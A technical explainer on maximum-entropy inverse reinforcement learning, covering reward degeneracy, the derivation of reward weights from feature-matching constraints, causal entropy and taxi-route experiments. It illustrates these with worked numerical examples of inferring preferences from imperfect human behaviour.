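# Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning as Bayesian Inference from Imperfect Human Demonstrations

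## Inferring what someone values from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person, animal or machine values from a record of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes down a reward, which is a number attached to each situation or action, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. Writing down the reward is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, pedestrians, the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither was confident of putting the trade-off into numbers, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

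Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a widely used method. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced it and applied it to GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The input is a set of averages, such as miles of interstate and hard left turns per trip, and the output is a set of weights that score each quantity as attractive or unattractive. One can read the calculation as Bayesian inference in which the averages constrain a prior assumption about behaviour. But taxi drivers take wrong turns, and people in general are forgetful, unpractised and easily tempted, so the method's usefulness depends on what the weights mean when they are inferred from flawed behaviour.

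### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

An observer sees actions but not the reward behind them, and many different rewards can explain the same actions. If the reward is zero everywhere, every behaviour is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any record of actions. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal and named this problem degeneracy.

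Researchers now call that collection the feasible reward set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) widen it for imperfect demonstrators by including any reward under which the observed behaviour comes within a stated loss of the best achievable. Some rewards in the set differ only in scale, which never alters the best behaviour, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Other differences do alter it, perhaps only in situations that the demonstrator never met. For example, a commuter whose town has no toll roads gives no evidence of what she would pay to save ten minutes, so two rewards that fit all her past trips equally well can predict different choices at her first toll road.

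### States, policies and features

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward. ("Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.) A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory τ, one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a single taxi trip. The return is the total reward along the trajectory. Many treatments multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows every part of the process except the reward, and has some trajectories from a demonstrator.

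A feature is a quantity that the observer can measure along a trajectory. Write f(τ) for the list of feature totals of trajectory τ; Ziebart and colleagues used 22 of them. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features,

R(τ) = θ · f(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + … + θₖfₖ(τ),

where the reward weights θ (theta) say how much each feature counts. The feature expectation of a policy is the average of f(τ) over the trajectories that the policy produces, written E_π[f(τ)]. For the demonstrator, the observer estimates it from m recorded trajectories by plain averaging:

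f̂ = [f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τₘ)] / m.

The maximum-entropy method uses only this observed average, f̂ or "f-hat", from the record. The features, which are chosen before inference begins, therefore limit which values it can infer. If a driver cares about scenery and no feature tracks scenery, directly or indirectly, no setting of θ can express that preference.

### Equal averages give equal returns

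The argument for relying on averages takes one line. Under a linear reward, the expected return of a policy is

E_π[R(τ)] = E_π[θ · f(τ)] = θ · E_π[f(τ)].

The weights are constants, so they come outside the average, and the expected return depends on the policy only through its feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return under every θ, including the true θ, which is unknown.

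Suppose one commuter always takes a route with 6 interstate miles and 4 turns. Another tosses a coin each morning to choose between a route with 10 miles and 2 turns and a route with 2 miles and 6 turns. Both average 6 miles and 4 turns. If a mile is worth +1 and a turn −1, the first commuter earns a reward of 2 every day, and the second earns 8 or −4, which also averages 2. With weights of −0.5 and −2, both average −11, and their average rewards are equal under any other weights too.

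Abbeel and Ng extend the argument to near matches. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and the two lists of feature expectations lie within a distance d of each other, then the expected returns differ by at most d. This bound is one reason to ask for agreement within a tolerance instead of exact agreement. Their algorithm finds weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps until the margin is small enough. Some mixture of the policies it has found then does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own unknown reward.

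Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward weights θ, and that its guarantee depends only on matching the averages. They also don't require a good demonstrator, only one who tries to optimise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". A learner that matches a careless driver's averages therefore gets the same return as that driver.

The argument also assumes that reward is linear in the features. If the coin-tossing commuter especially enjoys any trip with more than 8 interstate miles, she gets that pleasure half the time and the steady commuter never does, but average mileage doesn't reflect the difference. Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward isn't exactly linear in the features, the learner's extra shortfall is at most proportional to the largest gap between the true reward and its linear approximation.

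Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue against comparing an inferred reward with the true one number by number, since rewards that look different can produce identical behaviour. They prefer to compare the values of the two resulting policies under the true reward. This is a sensible test of imitation but a weak test of whether the inferred reward captures what the demonstrator wants, because a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature averages passes regardless of which reward weights produced it.

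The commuters also show that quite different habits can produce the same averages, so the averages don't determine the behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues resolve this second ambiguity by choosing the distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among all distributions matching the averages.

### Entropy and Bayes' rule, with coins

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. With natural logarithms, it is H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), which comes to 0.693 for a fair coin, 0.325 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 0 for a coin with two heads.

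Relative entropy, or KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, measures how far a distribution p departs from a reference distribution q, and is defined as D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]. It is 0.368 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time measured against a fair coin, but 0.511 for the fair coin measured against the 90% coin, so the order matters. When q gives every outcome the same probability, D(p‖q) equals the highest possible entropy minus the entropy of p (0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368), so maximising entropy gives the same distribution as minimising relative entropy to q.

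To illustrate the Bayesian terms, suppose a box holds three fair coins and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Somebody draws a coin without looking, tosses it once, and gets heads.

- The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the toss: 0.75 for a fair coin and 0.25 for the 90% coin.
- The likelihood is the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data: 0.5 for heads from a fair coin and 0.9 for heads from the other.
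- The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the toss. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood, giving 0.375 and 0.225, and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving 0.625 and 0.375.
- The maximum a posteriori estimate is the hypothesis with the highest posterior, here the fair coin at 0.625.

The 90% coin has the higher likelihood but is still less probable, because its prior probability was so much lower. A second head would make it slightly more probable than not, at 0.519. Someone who reports only the most probable hypothesis would then say the coin is biased and leave out that the odds are close to even.

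### Sixteen days out of twenty

A small example shows the difficulty. Each day a person picks option A or option B. The only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B. A trajectory is one day's choice, and a policy is the probability p of picking A. Over 20 days the person picks A 16 times, so the observed feature average is f̂ = 16/20 = 0.8. Before seeing these choices, the observer assumes a reference behaviour q that picks A or B with equal probability, so its feature expectation is 0.5. The reward is θ for A and 0 for B, and the observer wants to infer θ.

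In this case, matching the average determines the policy, since only p = 0.8 has a feature expectation of 0.8, but it does not determine θ. If the observer assumes that the person always chooses optimally, a positive θ would mean choosing A every day, and a negative θ would mean choosing B every day. The person chose A on sixteen days and B on four, so the observer must conclude that θ = 0, meaning that the person has no preference, even though they chose A four times as often as B.

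Any more sensible answer must explain how someone who prefers one option could choose the other, and there is more than one explanation.

### Random error, limited skill and systematic bias

Random errors are departures from the best behaviour that favour no particular direction, such as a slip of the hand or a moment's inattention. In the twenty-day record, the person likes A and on four scattered days picks B by accident. The maximum-entropy approach assumes errors of this kind. Gleave and Toyer describe its demonstrator as someone who maximises return plus a bonus for randomising between actions, so that poor actions count as random mistakes. The bonus also means that no recorded trajectory is impossible under the model, whereas a model of a perfect chooser would rule out any trajectory containing a mistake.

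Limited skill produces mistakes that depend on how hard the task is and how much practice the person has had. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. In the twenty-day example, a similar learner would try B on the first four days and choose A every day after that. The observed average would still be 0.8, because it doesn't depend on the order of the choices. Suppose an observer assumes only that a learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. The observer can work out which action is best for the learner, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee good estimates of how much better it is.

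Systematic bias means departures that recur in the same direction, such as those caused by impulsiveness or a false belief. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the walker knew the opening hours will infer that they like walks. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. If A is smoking and B is abstaining, a person with the same wish who smokes slightly less regularly also has an f̂ of 0.8, but prefers B.

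More data helps with some of these imperfections but not others. If a demonstrator is only more random than the observer assumes, the inferred weights all shrink by the same factor, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But if the demonstrator is mistaken about the objective, no number of demonstrations will remove the resulting error.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates. If she mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 60% of the time seems to her to work 80% of the time. Her choices then have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user for whom the option does work 80% of the time, provided the success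 rates of all other options are adjusted in the same way and both users start with the same beliefs. An observer who sees only their actions cannot tell the two users apart, however long the observer watches. The theorem covers misperception at fixed rates. Whether actions alone can expose a bias that changes with the person's beliefs, such as confirmation bias, remains open.

A model can predict behavior accurately and still be wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly but gets the person's values badly wrong. Kim and colleagues note that methods that fit a reward by maximum likelihood similarly tend to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, whether or not it serves the demonstrator well. In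 the twenty-day example, any weight that reproduces 0.8 will forecast the twenty-first day about as well as the record allows, for the person who slips, the person who was learning and the reluctant smoker. That accuracy doesn't show whether the weight is something the person values or only a summary of what the person did.

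## How exact constraints produce reward weights

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the observer describes the demonstrator's behaviour with a distribution p over trajectories. Among all the distributions that reproduce the observed averages exactly, the observer picks the one closest to the reference behaviour q. The reward weights come out of this calculation. We assume for now that every action has one certain outcome, as when a driver who turns left always ends up on the street to the left.

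### From a constraint to a formula

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in terms of relative entropy:

minimise D(p‖q) = Σ p(τ) ln[p(τ)/q(τ)]

subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̂ and Σ p(τ) = 1.

If q gives every trajectory the same probability, this is the maximum-entropy problem that Ziebart and colleagues posed in 2008.

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a price attached. The prices are known as multipliers. Here there is one multiplier for each feature, collected in the list θ, and one more, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

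L = Σ p(τ) ln[p(τ)/q(τ)] − θ · [Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̂] − λ[Σ p(τ) − 1].

At the minimum, a tiny change in any single probability p(τ) leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

ln p(τ) − ln q(τ) + 1 − θ · f(τ) − λ = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) times a constant, exp(λ − 1), which must take whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Hence

p_θ(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)).

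Z(θ) is known as the partition function. The remaining task is to find the θ for which p_θ has the right averages.

A short identity confirms that this p_θ really is the closest distribution to q. The quantity ln[p_θ(τ)/q(τ)] equals θ · f(τ) − ln Z(θ), and its average is θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ) under every distribution that matches f̂. It follows that, for any matching p,

D(p‖q) = D(p‖p_θ) + D(p_θ‖q).

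The term D(p‖p_θ) is positive unless p and p_θ are the same, so every other matching distribution is further from q.

In the twenty-day example, where q is an even split between A and B, the formula gives

p(A) = 0.5e^θ / (0.5e^θ + 0.5) = e^θ / (e^θ + 1).

Setting this to 0.8 gives e^θ = 4, so θ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The assumption of perfect choices forced θ = 0. The exponential formula allows a person who prefers A to choose B on some days, so a moderate preference for A can explain this record.

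### Why the multipliers act as reward weights

Nothing in the problem mentioned rewards. The multipliers began as prices on a constraint, and calling them reward weights needs a justification.

Part of it comes from comparing two trajectories. The formula implies

p_θ(τ₁)/p_θ(τ₂) = [q(τ₁)/q(τ₂)] × exp(θ · f(τ₁) − θ · f(τ₂)).

If q gives two trajectories equal weight, they are equally probable when their scores θ · f(τ) are equal, and a trajectory whose score is one unit higher is about 2.718 times as probable. The score therefore ranks trajectories as a linear reward would.

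The formula also describes a demonstrator who pursues the reward θ · f(τ) but incurs a penalty for departing from the reference behaviour q. The demonstrator's net reward is E_p[θ · f(τ)] − D(p‖q), which equals ln Z(θ) − D(p‖p_θ) and is therefore highest when p = p_θ. With a uniform q, the penalty amounts to the bonus for randomising that Gleave and Toyer describe. In the twenty-day example with θ = 1.386, always choosing A earns a reward of 1.386 and incurs a penalty of 0.693, for a net reward of 0.693. Tossing a coin earns 0.693 with no penalty, so the net reward is the same. Choosing A on 80% of days earns 1.109 and incurs a penalty of 0.193, for a net reward of 0.916, the highest available.

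These facts about the formula make θ a reward only for a demonstrator who chooses in this way. Gleave and Toyer call the reward interpretation "(somewhat) justified" because the method's equations resemble those for ordinary optimal planning.

The formula removes two of the degeneracies in inverse reinforcement learning. A reward of zero now predicts only q, and doubling the reward to θ = 2.773 raises the predicted share of days on which the person chooses A from 80% to 94%. But the formula fixes the scale of the reward by assuming a set amount of randomness in the person's choices. A person with a stronger preference who acted on it more erratically could also choose A 80% of the time.

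The method determines a unique distribution p_θ, but it determines unique reward weights θ only if none of the features is redundant. Snoswell and colleagues say that the reward parameters are unique without stating this condition. Suppose the observer counts choices of A and choices of B as two features. Only the difference between their weights affects the predictions, so weights of 1.386 and 0 fit as well as 5 and 3.614. The Pittsburgh taxi features have the same redundancy. They record the miles driven on each type of road and at each speed, and both sets add up to the length of the trip. Adding 1 to every road-type weight and subtracting 1 from every speed weight therefore changes no trip's reward. A reader who judges how much drivers dislike local roads from that one weight may be relying on an arbitrary number.

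### One weight vector, not a distribution over rewards

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximises the entropy of p(τ), a distribution over trajectories, and finally selects the single weight vector that makes the demonstrations most probable. The equations in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) follow these steps, but the text mistakenly describes the method's aim as finding "a distribution over reward functions".

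In the twenty-day example, the distribution gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the inferred reward is a single number, 1.386. The 0.8 is the probability that the person picks A on a given day, not the probability that the person prefers A. Choosing A on 8 of 10 days, or on 800 of 1,000, would give the same reward, even though the longest record is far better evidence. Maximum entropy keeps the prediction of behaviour as uncertain as the averages allow, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward. Measuring that requires a prior on the weights and a posterior computed from it.

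### The same weights maximise the likelihood

In the twenty-day example, a line of algebra gives θ. In larger problems, the observer finds it by solving the dual problem, which has the multipliers as its unknowns instead of the probabilities. Substituting p_θ into the Lagrangian leaves

g(θ) = θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ).

g(θ) never exceeds the smallest relative entropy that the constraints allow, and equals it at the θ that maximises g. In the example, g(1.386) = 0.8 × 1.386 − ln 2.5 = 0.193, which is the relative entropy of the 80% policy with respect to a fair coin.

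The dual turns out to be a familiar statistical quantity. If the m demonstrations are independent draws from p_θ, their average log-likelihood is

(1/m) Σ ln p_θ(τᵢ) = θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ) + (1/m) Σ ln q(τᵢ).

The last term doesn't contain θ, so maximising the dual is the same calculation as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Anyone who simply assumed the exponential formula and fitted it by maximum likelihood would get the same weights. The entropy argument gives a reason for choosing that formula.

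The gradient, which gives the direction in which g rises fastest, has a simple form:

∇g(θ) = f̂ − E_{p_θ}[f(τ)].

It is the observed feature averages minus the predicted ones. This suggests a training loop:

1. Compute f̂ from the demonstrations and start with θ = 0.
2. Compute the feature expectations that the current θ predicts.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the model underpredicts and lower the weight of each feature that it overpredicts, in proportion to the gap.
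4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gaps are negligible.

For the twenty-day example, with each change in θ equal to four times the gap, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | θ | Predicted share of A | Gap from 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 0.769 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1.326 | 0.790 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 1.365 | 0.797 | 0.003 |
| Limit | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0 |

The loop can't get stuck on a false peak, because g is concave: its curvature is minus the variance of the features under p_θ. (Ziebart and colleagues call the log-likelihood convex in 2008, but they maximise it, and concavity is the property that helps.)

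Step 2 takes most of the computation. A driver with two choices at each of 20 junctions has more than a million possible routes, and a real city has too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination. At each junction, they add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip, reusing the sums from the junctions that come next. They use these sums to calculate the probability of each turn, then work forwards from the starting point to calculate the expected number of visits to each road.

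The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not weighted sums, such as the output of a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that this seems to work well in practice, although the original justification from matching feature averages no longer applies.

### When the weights become infinite

Suppose the person picks A on all 20 days, so that f̂ = 1. The model predicts A on 99.3% of days with a weight of 5 and on 99.995% with a weight of 10, but no finite weight gives 100%. The gap between f̂ and the predicted frequency therefore stays positive, and the training loop raises θ forever.

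Choosing A every day still solves the constrained problem, but the exponential formula cannot express this solution because it gives some probability to every option that q allows. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, state two conditions that rule out such cases. Some distribution must be able to produce the observed averages, and the solution must give every option a positive probability. A perfect record violates the second condition. Random outcomes can violate the first, as when a gambler wins seven out of ten bets on a fair coin, since no way of betting has an expected success rate of 70%.

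An ordinary preference can produce an infinite weight. Someone who has a 90% chance of choosing A each day has about a 12% chance of choosing it 20 days in a row. The weight that describes this person is ln 9, or about 2.197, but after such a run the method returns infinity. This failure is more likely when there are many features. If a driver happens to make no hard left turns in the recorded trips, that feature's average is at its lowest possible value, and its weight diverges to minus infinity. The model then treats a manoeuvre missing from a small sample as one the driver would never make.

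Ziebart and colleagues point out that the formula is correct in every case if the constraints only have to hold to within a small deviation ε. A prior that penalizes large weights also keeps them finite.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method on a large scale in 2008, using Pittsburgh taxi data. They collected more than 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks and split it into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. Of the rest, they used 20% for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 deterministic transitions between them. They fitted one set of weights to all the drivers and, to save time, considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes.

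Each model predicted a trip's route from its origin and destination. One competing model picks the fastest route based on road speeds. Another, maximum margin planning, fits weights so that the demonstrated routes score better than the alternatives by a clear margin. A third, the action-based model, assigns probabilities one turn at a time, based on the cost of the best route remaining after each turn.

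The action-based model also uses random choices and exponentials, but it can assign different probabilities to routes. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, so each gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues object that the action-based model may not give the highest-reward route the highest probability.

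| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap in log-probability means that it gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-based model did, taking a geometric average. (The paper's text and its table caption disagree about whether this last measure used training trips or test trips.)

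The method predicted only about one percentage point more of the distance than its best competitor, and a rule with no learned preferences predicted 72%. The experiment was good evidence that the method could forecast routes on a real road network. It could not test whether the weights were right, because it had no independent measure of what the drivers cared about.

### Random outcomes and apparent control over luck

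So far, every action has had one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, a trajectory depends on both the demonstrator's choices and chance, and the exponential formula does not separate the two.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a simplified example from Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. A traveller can take a long road that always reaches the goal, or a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. The goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so a sensible traveller avoids it.

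Now let q follow the probabilities of the environment and apply the formula without discounting. The long road gets a weight of 1 × e¹, the lucky shortcut 0.5 × e¹, and the unlucky shortcut 0.5 × e^(−100), which is practically zero. After normalising, the model predicts the long road two-thirds of the time, the lucky shortcut one-third of the time, and the unlucky shortcut almost never. No traveller can behave like this, because anyone who takes the shortcut on a third of their trips will meet disaster on a sixth of them.

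The error arises because the optimisation ranges over all distributions over trajectories, including ones that no policy could produce. It can therefore change the odds of a coin toss, subject to a penalty in relative entropy. In this example, making a win on the shortcut certain incurs a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693 units of reward, and avoids an even chance of losing 100, so the agent appears to choose the outcome.

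In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula differently. They imagined fixing every random outcome in advance, which makes the world deterministic, and then averaging the predictions over all possible sets of outcomes. Because that average is usually too hard to compute, they assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every set of outcomes. Even without these assumptions, the average is flawed because the traveller seems to know the result before choosing. It predicts that the traveller takes the shortcut half the time when the shortcut is going to succeed, and stays on the long road when it is going to fail.

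### Causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues repaired this in 2010 by changing which entropy they maximise. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts: the unpredictability of the environment's responses, and the unpredictability of the agent's actions given what the agent has seen so far. The second part is the causal entropy,

H(A‖S) = Σ_t E[−ln π(a_t | s_t)],

where π is the policy, which may change from step to step. The observer maximises only this part, subject to the same feature constraints, and holds the environment's probabilities fixed. The search therefore covers only distributions that some policy can produce.

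The solution works backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + E[V(s′) | s, a],

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)].

Here f(s, a) is one step's contribution to the feature totals, s′ is the next state, and V is zero after the last step. Q is the value of an action, and V is a softened maximum of those values. Replacing the softened maximum with an ordinary one would give the standard method for computing an optimal policy.

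The repair lies in the average over next states. Causal entropy averages the values themselves, so the shortcut is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5. The earlier formula averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm, which gives ln(0.5e¹ + 0.5e^(−100)) = 0.307. One disastrous outcome drags an ordinary average down, but it hardly affects an average of exponentials. The three models make these predictions:

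| Model | Long road | Shortcut, success | Shortcut, disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 average over outcomes | 75% | 25% | almost 0 |
| 2008 tractable formula | 67% | 33% | almost 0 |
| Causal entropy | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Under causal entropy, the chance of taking the shortcut is about 1 in 10²², and success and disaster on it are equally likely, as they should be. The gradient is still the observed averages minus the predicted ones, so the same training loop works. When outcomes are certain, the environment contributes no entropy and the two methods agree, so the answer in the twenty-day example is still 1.386.

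Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter hovering task. They added noise to a good controller's actions and recorded five flawed flights of 100 steps each. Maximum margin planning learned a poor cost function because no cost function made flights with the demonstrated feature averages optimal. The best controller for the cost function learned with causal entropy performed at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. The result is encouraging for learning from imperfect behaviour, but the imperfections were random noise around a good policy, which is the kind of error the model assumes.

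### Exact computation of the earlier formula

Snoswell and colleagues revisited the 2008 formula because they considered its derivation for random environments heuristic. They showed that the formula exactly solves the relative-entropy problem when q is the distribution given by the environment's probabilities alone. Their derivation also connects the formula to relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, whose q includes a baseline policy as well as the environment. If all trajectories have the same length, the 2008 method is the special case of relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in which the baseline policy chooses every action with equal probability.

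This derivation shows which problem the formula solves, and the traveller's 67% and 33% are the exact solution to that problem. The derivation therefore doesn't fix the trouble with luck.

Snoswell and colleagues also proved that the algorithms published in 2008, and in a 2010 revision of the paper, don't always compute the formula's feature expectations correctly. They report that the original authors confirmed this. Their counterexample is a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published algorithms predict that the agent visits all states equally often, whatever the reward, but under the exact formula it visits states with higher rewards more often.

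The counterexample is valid, but it also shows the weakness of the exact formula. In such a world no action makes any difference, so a real agent would visit all states equally often. The published algorithms predict this behavior, even though they compute the formula wrongly.

The exact algorithm nevertheless did much better in an experiment on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice. Over 50 repeats with 50 demonstrations each, its average error was 55.2, compared with 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the revision. The error is how much value the best policy for the learned reward loses under the true reward. The exact algorithm's error didn't fall to zero with more data, which Snoswell and colleagues traced to the demonstrations, where even an optimal agent reached the goal only about 82% of the time. When they removed the failed attempts, the error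 was zero. This might be expected, since the model treats a slip as partly a choice. Outside a simulation, though, removing failures is risky because it discards evidence of how dangerous a route is.

Snoswell and colleagues then trained on 13,551 taxi trips from Porto and tested on 5,808 more. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than a shortest-path rule, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule. Random outcomes can't explain the difference, because the Porto road network has none. The wide variation in trip length may partly explain it, since they say the earlier algorithms supported only trajectories of equal length.

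### A guarantee about prediction

Choosing the most uncommitted distribution has a formal justification as a strategy in a game. A forecaster announces a probability for each outcome, and an opponent then picks the true distribution from all those with the known feature averages. When outcome x occurs, the forecaster's loss is −ln p(x), which is large if the forecaster gave x a low probability. Grünwald and Dawid proved in 2004 that, under suitable conditions, the maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

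Suppose the person in the twenty-day example has a third option, C, and the observer knows only that the person chooses A with probability 0.8. The opponent can divide the remaining 0.2 between B and C in any way. The maximum-entropy forecast is 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C, and its expected loss is 0.639 however the opponent divides the remainder. A forecaster who favours B and assigns 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.558 if the opponent gives the whole remainder to B, but 0.778 if the opponent gives it all to C.

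The general proof uses the exponential formula again. With a uniform q, the logarithm of p_θ(τ) is a constant plus θ · f(τ), so its average is the same under every distribution with the required feature averages. A forecaster who predicts p_θ therefore has the same expected loss whichever of these distributions the opponent picks. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss when the true distribution is p_θ.

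In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues extended the theorem to sequences of actions in a random environment, where the forecaster must predict each action from what has already happened. In that setting, the guarantee holds for maximum causal entropy but not for the 2008 treatment of random outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the true averages are known, but an exact constraint uses the sample averages instead. Suppose a person chooses A on sixteen of twenty days. The guarantee holds if their true rate of choosing A is 0.8, but not if it is 0.7 and the sample came out high by chance.

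The guarantee also applies only to predicting behaviour, not to recovering values, because the demonstrator's real reward is not part of the game. For the reluctant smoker, 80% is the correct predicted probability of smoking, but the inferred weight on smoking is +1.386 when the smoker's real weight is negative.

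## Feature averages as constraints on a prior over behaviour

Maximum entropy takes all the distributions that match the observed averages and keeps the one with the highest entropy. A Bayesian observer would give every possible behaviour a probability and revise those probabilities as evidence came in. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) set out such a calculation in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* and argue that maximum entropy is a special case of it. Their examples come from physics, regression and economics, so the framework needs some adapting to apply to demonstrations, and part of it doesn't carry over.

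### Behaviours as hypotheses

Foley and Scharfenaker begin with an urn of unknown composition. Each hypothesis is one possible composition, given as the relative frequencies of the colours in the urn. For a demonstrator, trajectories replace colours, and a hypothesis is a distribution p that gives how often the person would produce each trajectory in the long run. If outcomes are random, the hypotheses should include only distributions that some policy can produce.

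Draws from the urn count as evidence through the likelihood. Let p̂ be the frequency of each trajectory in m demonstrations. The likelihood of a hypothesis p is proportional to exp(−m D(p̂‖p)), so a hypothesis far from p̂ loses probability, and it loses more when there are more demonstrations.

Sometimes the observer also knows an expected value from theory or from a separate measurement. Physicists can measure the energy of a gas, for example, without following a single molecule. This knowledge restricts the prior, which gives zero probability to any hypothesis with a different expected value. Among the remaining hypotheses, the prior favours high entropy and is proportional to exp(H(p)). The posterior is therefore

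P(p | record) ∝ exp(H(p)) × exp(−m D(p̂‖p))

for every p that satisfies the constraints, and zero for every other p. With a reference behaviour q that isn't uniform, −D(p‖q) takes the place of H(p). (Foley and Scharfenaker themselves prefer constraints that hold only approximately.)

In the twenty-day example, suppose first that the observer has no constraint, only the record of sixteen A's and four B's. The prior favours a person who chooses evenly over a person who always chooses A by a factor of only 2. The likelihood is p¹⁶(1 − p)⁴, where p is now the probability of A. The posterior peaks at 0.789 and has a mean of 0.764 and a standard deviation of 0.088. The mean is also the probability of A on day 21. Maximum entropy gives a point estimate of 0.8, with no standard deviation.

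The reward weights θ don't appear in this posterior, because its hypotheses concern what the person does. θ identifies the posterior's peak only when the observer knows the expected features and has no record, in which case the peak is the exponential distribution p_θ from the previous section. Most other distributions that satisfy the constraints don't correspond to any θ. With three options and a single feature that marks A, probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 satisfy the constraint, but no weight on A can produce them from a uniform q. An observer who wants probabilities for rewards must restrict the hypotheses to the exponential family and put a prior on θ, as Foley and Scharfenaker do when they don't know the expected value.

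### The same record used twice

The energy of the gas and a sample of its molecules would be separate pieces of information. But in inverse reinforcement learning, the observer computes the feature averages f̂ from the demonstrations, so restricting the prior to distributions with those averages and then multiplying by the likelihood of the same demonstrations uses the averages twice.

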